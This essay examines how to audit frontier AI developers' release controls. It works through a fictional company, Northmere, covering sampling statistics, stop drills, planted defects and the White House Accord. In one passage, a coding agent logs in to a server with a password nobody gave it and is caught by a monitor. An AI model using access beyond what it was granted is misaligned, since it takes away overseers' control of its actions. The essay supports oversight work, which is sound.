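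### Northmere's ten days

Four requests reach Northmere's managers between the test result on 4 May and the launch on the 14th.

On 5 May the operations team reports that, until a week after launch, it can't fully staff the overnight rota of engineers who can withdraw the chat product. The release conditions require a full rota. The board committee approves an exception until 21 May, on condition that two engineers from another team cover the nights. If the rota is still short on that date, Northmere stops accepting new customers.

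On 7 May the head of product proposes cutting the permission test to 1,000 tasks, so that it ends on the 11th and the agent can launch on time. The head of testing shows Marsh how the shorter test would affect the pass mark. Marsh rejects the proposal and signs the decision record the next day, with the full test included.

On 9 May a monitor catches the model, which Northmere's staff already use as a coding agent, logging in to a server with a password nobody gave it. The engineer on call stops all staff use of the agent within 20 minutes. By the next morning the research team has changed the password and wants the agent back, because several hundred engineers are working more slowly without it. The head of testing asks the other on-call teams whether they have seen anything similar. One had noticed the same thing in April and filed it as a configuration error. The agent stays off until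 13 May, when the testers have a test that reproduces the behaviour and the model passes it under the new restrictions. The heads of research and testing both sign the restart, and Marsh adds the episode to the evidence on whether customers should get the agent.

On 11 May the head of product suggests amending the safety framework so that Northmere can match any feature a rival has released. The idea may have some merit, and the committee puts it on the agenda for June. The change can't apply to this model, because the head of testing signed its test plan months ago.

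## Auditing whether the controls work

Northmere's file on the May launch contains a signed decision, a reply to every objection and an exception with an expiry date. But the people whose work the file describes also wrote it, so a director can't tell from the file alone whether the testers ran 400 tasks, or whether anybody acted when the exception for the overnight rota expired on 21 May. An audit, which is an independent check of evidence against a stated rule, can answer both questions.

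Testers find out how the model behaves, while auditors check whether the testers tested the version that customers got, whether Marsh set the pass mark before the results came in, and whether she signed before the launch.

Outside checks of frontier AI developers have mostly focused on their models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, noted that developers hire outsiders to test particular abilities and safeguards, and obtain security certificates. The paper found little evidence that anyone checked governance across a whole company, or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

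### Good rules that nobody follows

Auditors check whether a control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people do follow it and it does its job (operating effectiveness). Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies, and it required staff to fix critical software flaws within 48 hours. An auditor who read only the policies would have approved them, but in 2017 hackers used a flaw that had stayed open for about two months to take personal data on roughly 147 million people.

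Northmere's rule that engineers can withdraw a model within an hour is well designed. The only evidence that it works in practice is a rehearsal on 2 April, and everyone involved knew the date in advance.

### Who audits, and what they may see

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal auditors can tell a board how far to trust managers' reports and can receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett recommends having both internal and outside auditors, because outside auditors usually see a company at only one moment and developers are more willing to show secrets to insiders.

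In 2023 Schuett found internal audit teams at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but no public sign of one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that such companies should have one. But a team may spend its whole year on accounts and payroll, so having one doesn't show that release controls are audited. Schuett concedes that internal audit costs money, slows work down and has little empirical evidence behind it, and that it helps only if the auditors are able and willing to find fault. Managers also have to act on the findings. Barings' auditors found the fault that ruined the bank, but its managers didn't fix it.

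Gomez and colleagues compare staffing audits with employees, a hired firm, or a mixture of the two. Employees know the company and can see secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may think the company is just checking its own work. Someone who moves from testing to audit should not audit controls they recently helped to design. A hired firm brings experience and can start quickly, but it needs access to sensitive material and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, with an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists. A company can change its approach later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from a hired firm to a mixture and then to a mostly in-house team.

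Northmere employs a head of audit and one other auditor, and pays for outside specialists when the auditors need to judge a technical test. The board committee hires the head of audit and sets their pay.

The evidence auditors can see limits what they can conclude. They can judge how controls are designed from organisation charts, policies and procedures, but to judge how the controls operate they also need interviews, incident records, logs and test results. If a company withholds these, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only "limited assurance", a weaker form of conclusion, and to explain what they could not check. Developers have reason to be careful, since leaked model weights could do great harm. However, auditors rarely need the weights to trace a decision. Northmere's auditors need the short fingerprint of each model, the signatures and the logs, so secrecy is a weaker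 reason for refusing an audit of decisions than for refusing a test of the model.

### Choosing the scope

Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels.

| Level | What the auditors check | Findings go out of date | Cost | A question for Northmere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of dangerous abilities, and safeguards such as classifiers | Quickly | High | Do the 3,000 permission tasks resemble customers' work? |
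| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | Do all the servers refuse a model without two signatures? |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and what the board sees | Slowest | Low | Did Marsh have the evidence before she signed? |

Governance audits are cheap, but on their own they can miss failing technical controls. At Equifax, the paperwork looked sound while the technical controls were failing. To catch such failures, auditors can take one serious risk, work out the steps by which it could happen, and check the controls along that path at all three levels. For the risk that Northmere's agent breaks into a customer's systems, they would check the permission test, the monitors, the ability to withdraw the agent and Marsh's decision.

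Auditing the controls takes a lot of time. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days for auditing tests of cyber-attack abilities, 100 for classifiers and 80 for incident response, which is more than a year's work for one person. The figures are illustrative, and no frontier developer has published real ones.

Most companies audit their riskiest areas once a year. Northmere makes a major release about every six and a half weeks, so a yearly report could describe a process that is eight releases old. Northmere therefore traces a sample of decisions each quarter. It also reserves some of the auditors' time for quick reviews after incidents. Gomez and colleagues expect these reviews to take six to eight weeks.

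### Tracing a decision from evidence to approval

The auditors start with a decision and work backward. Marsh's record of 8 May gives six failures in 400, so they count the failures in the raw transcripts instead of relying on the testers' summary. They check that the fingerprint of the model in those transcripts matches the one on the servers from 14 May, and that the chat product was released with its tools switched off. They separately ask the heads of testing and product what each objected to, and compare the answers with the record.

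Next the auditors check whether the signatures on each decision came before the first customer request. People can backdate documents, so the auditors take the signing times from the signing system and the request time from the server logs. A program can do this for all 108 decisions, so they don't need to sample.

A list of approvals can't include a launch that nobody approved, so an auditor who samples only from that list will miss it. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, so an inspector could not have found it by sampling the work records.

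Northmere's auditors therefore also work from the servers back to the register. They list every fingerprint that the servers loaded during the year, including any servers that partners run, and look for the approval of each. If the servers loaded 111 versions and the register holds 108, the three unregistered versions matter more than anything in the sample. This check would have caught something like the tests that Microsoft staff ran in India without the required approval.

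### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose the auditors pick n decisions at random and find that none broke a rule. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

and the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below it.

| Clean decisions | The breach rate is probably below |
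|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A year of eight major releases without a violation is therefore weak evidence that a company follows its own rules. A company that broke them on one major release in ten would have a 43% chance of such a year. Waiting for more major releases doesn't help, because Northmere would need more than seven years to make 59, and it would have rewritten the rules by then.

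The hundred smaller decisions are where the numbers are. Tracing 59 of them at three hours each takes 177 hours, about a month of one auditor's time. If they are all clean, the breach rate for smaller decisions is probably below 5%. If one has a breach, the limit rises to about 8%, and the auditors would need 93 decisions with no more than one breach to get back under 5%. (A clean sample of 45 would be enough to show that fewer than five of last year's 100 broke a rule, but the board also wants to know about next year.)

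Auditors can find 59 clean files and still miss broken rules, because people break rules when they are in a hurry and most smaller decisions are routine. Suppose managers made ten of the hundred decisions in the last days before a promised launch, and broke a rule in five of those ten. Ten files picked at random would include at least one of the five only 42% of the time. If the auditors read the files on the ten hurried decisions instead, they would find all five. Northmere's auditors do both, because they need the random sample for the calculation and are more likely to find broken rules among the hurried decisions.

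The auditors also have to decide beforehand what counts as a breach. At Northmere, a reply that arrives three hours late and a launch without a signature are both breaches. The report lists them separately so that many late replies don't obscure an unsigned launch, which matters more.

### Stop drills

Auditors learn little about whether the company could stop a major release by sampling smaller decisions, because the head of product is responsible for the smaller ones and nobody has yet tried to stop a major release. Northmere tests that ability with drills.

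Some companies rely on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. Gomez and colleagues list the results among the evidence an auditor should collect. The exercises can reveal a missing phone number, but not a switch that doesn't work. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, put new trading software on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. Staff had no written procedure for responding. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

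Northmere runs a drill each month without warning the staff on duty. The auditors time it from the first alert until the last server has stopped running the model. In June, Northmere also rehearses the board committee's veto on a mock release. In one drill each year, Marsh, by prior agreement with the committee, phones the engineer on duty and tells them to restart a stopped model without the second signature, and the engineer passes by refusing.

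Twelve clean drills in a year would show only that the failure rate is probably below 22%, a slightly tighter bound than eight clean releases would give. Staff who suspect a drill will also behave better than they would under real pressure. Auditors can learn much more from a failed drill, because they can investigate what went wrong.

### Planted defects

Northmere already plants flaws in agents' work to test its reviewers, and its auditors can test the release process in the same way.

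In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a company with little more than a postal address. They applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to hold radioactive material and got it within 28 days. They also applied in Maryland, but withdrew when the regulator there wanted to visit the site first. The test revealed how each regulator handled a fake applicant, which the investigators could not have learned by reading the regulators' procedures.

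Northmere's auditors send reviewers 20 defective release files a year. In some, the test results belong to an earlier version of the model. In others, somebody changed the pass mark after the results came in, or an objection has no reply. If the reviewers catch 17, their true rate is probably between 62% and 97%. The three misses may be more useful than the rate. If all three had results from an earlier version, a program that compares the fingerprints of the tested model and the release model would catch that mistake every time.

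A fake file with planted defects could lead to a real launch, so the fake files use fingerprints of models that the servers can't load. One member of the board committee holds the list of fakes. Results go to the team as a whole and stay out of performance reviews, because reviewers who fear being caught out will spend more effort spotting fakes than judging models. Reviewers still lose time, since about one file in six is fake.

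### What the board should see

Directors can't read 108 files, so they will want a few numbers, and each of them has an innocent-looking way of being wrong.

| Measure | Northmere's year | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | 9 of 30 | Owners may give way on wording and refuse whatever would delay a launch |
| Exceptions granted and expired | 24 granted, 22 closed on time | Fewer requests may mean that staff have stopped asking. An exception also closes when the company drops the condition |
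| Time allowed for review of a major release | 9 days on average | One rushed review disappears in the average, and a file can sit unread for nine days |
| Time to withdraw a model in a drill | 41 minutes | Staff may have guessed that a drill was coming |

The figure in the third row is the easiest to improve. Northmere reports the shortest review time instead of the average because if seven reviews took between nine and twelve days and the eighth took one, the average would still be about nine. For the first row, the auditors read all nine changes and sort them by whether the release itself, its safeguards or only the text changed. Nobody's bonus depends on any of these figures, because they can look good despite a serious failure. Transocean's executives should not have received safety bonuses for 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, for the same reason.

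The auditors also send the board individual findings. In the format that Gomez and colleagues suggest, each finding has a rating, a likely effect, a recommendation, and a named manager with a deadline. One finding at Northmere concerns the overnight rota. It was still an engineer short on 21 May, when the company should have stopped accepting new customers, but sign-ups stayed open until 26 May because everyone assumed that somebody else would close them. The fix is a program that closes sign-ups when an exception lapses. The head of operations has until 30 September to put it in place, and the auditors will test it the next day.

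Companies often skip the follow-up audit that checks whether problems were fixed. Equifax's auditors reported in 2015 that staff had left more than 8,500 known security flaws unfixed. US Senate investigators later found that the company never carried out a follow-up audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers of control, and on 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates for them.

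| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What "alignment" means and how to measure it |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is of managers |
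| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | 31 December 2026 to hire one | Who qualifies, what they test, when they finish and who sees the result |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that managers fix the problems | A meeting by 31 January 2027 | What it must do about a serious finding |

Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies only "will aim to" hold the board committee's meeting by the January date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government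 will not appoint a common auditor and that the signatories have no common testing method.

A developer could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to certify its computer security, to test one model for dangerous abilities, or to trace 59 release decisions back to their evidence. Only the third audit would show whether its release process works, and a developer that feared the result could choose one of the others and still hire an auditor on time.

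Among the accord's supporters, Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Trump said it was "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The National Law Review argues more cautiously that a legal duty to have working controls and independent tests might hold up better over time than detailed technical rules. The signatories themselves acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. KSL found AI founders and investors in San Francisco pleased with the government's light touch, partly because they expected it to raise profits.

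In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who formerly worked on AI policy at Google, argued that the accord might have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. He added that companies want a sceptical public to trust them, and that many of their own staff are worried.

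The wording weakens the legal part of this argument. Connor Martin used to help negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he noted that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only for their regular meetings. That makes it hard to say a company has broken a promise to adopt the layers. The December dates are firmer, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't, and Mehta's argument probably fits them better. Martin's larger complaint is that the accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged.

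Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, said that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Gary Marcus, in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, paraphrased it as an agreement not to be regulated. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

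Khanna's change would do more than the others to make the accord useful, because a company can keep an unwelcome audit private. But an agency would need staff who can understand the reports.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic had begun to arrange outside review before the accord. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for review of the company's risk reports by at least one outside party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so this partly addresses the problem of companies choosing their own reviewers.

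The commitment to have a review applies only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers that it has significantly redacted the report, as Williams and Freund explained of version 3.0. Under the current definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Until then, a review depends on Anthropic choosing to have one or the trustees asking for one.

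These reviewers assess the reasoning in a risk report but may not trace the decisions behind it. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, according to Gomez and colleagues. METR could identify where the evidence was strong or weak, but could not say much about whether staff had done what the answers described.

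Anthropic has also checked its own compliance, and in October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, and few companies would have published them. In three of the four cases, its response included changing the policy, such as by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Each change may have been right, but an outside reviewer would have been better placed to judge whether the policy or the company's conduct was at fault.

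### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

A company that selects, pays and can replace its auditor has influence over the result. The auditor can favor the company without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, sampling the routine files or describing a serious finding as an area for improvement. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them and someone else rechecked their work.

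Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*. Her firm stands to gain if companies must buy accredited audits, but it is a good question. Financial auditors have had inspectors since the Enron scandal. In 46% of the audits that the US inspectorate reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits to review, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Even so, these were experienced firms working to detailed standards. AI auditors don't yet have such standards, and no national body in the United States inspects them, although California's new scheme will cover some.

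Northmere can do a good deal about this without waiting for a law:

- The board committee chooses the outside auditor, sets the fee in advance and agrees the scope. Marsh's office has no part in it.
- The contract lasts three years, and the company can't renew it at once or end it early without publishing the reason.
- The firm may sell Northmere nothing else.
- It publishes a one-page opinion, which includes anything it asked to see and didn't get.

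The company still pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants work from other developers may not want a reputation for being harsh. Few firms understand both auditing and frontier models, so a strict rule against auditors doing other business with Northmere could leave it with nobody to hire. Northmere might then have to accept an evaluator that already tests its models, and have a different firm check the decisions.

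The outside auditor also checks the internal auditors' work. Each year it picks ten of the 59 decisions they passed and traces them again from the raw logs. If the internal auditors had wrongly passed six of the 59, the outside auditor would catch at least one about 69% of the time.
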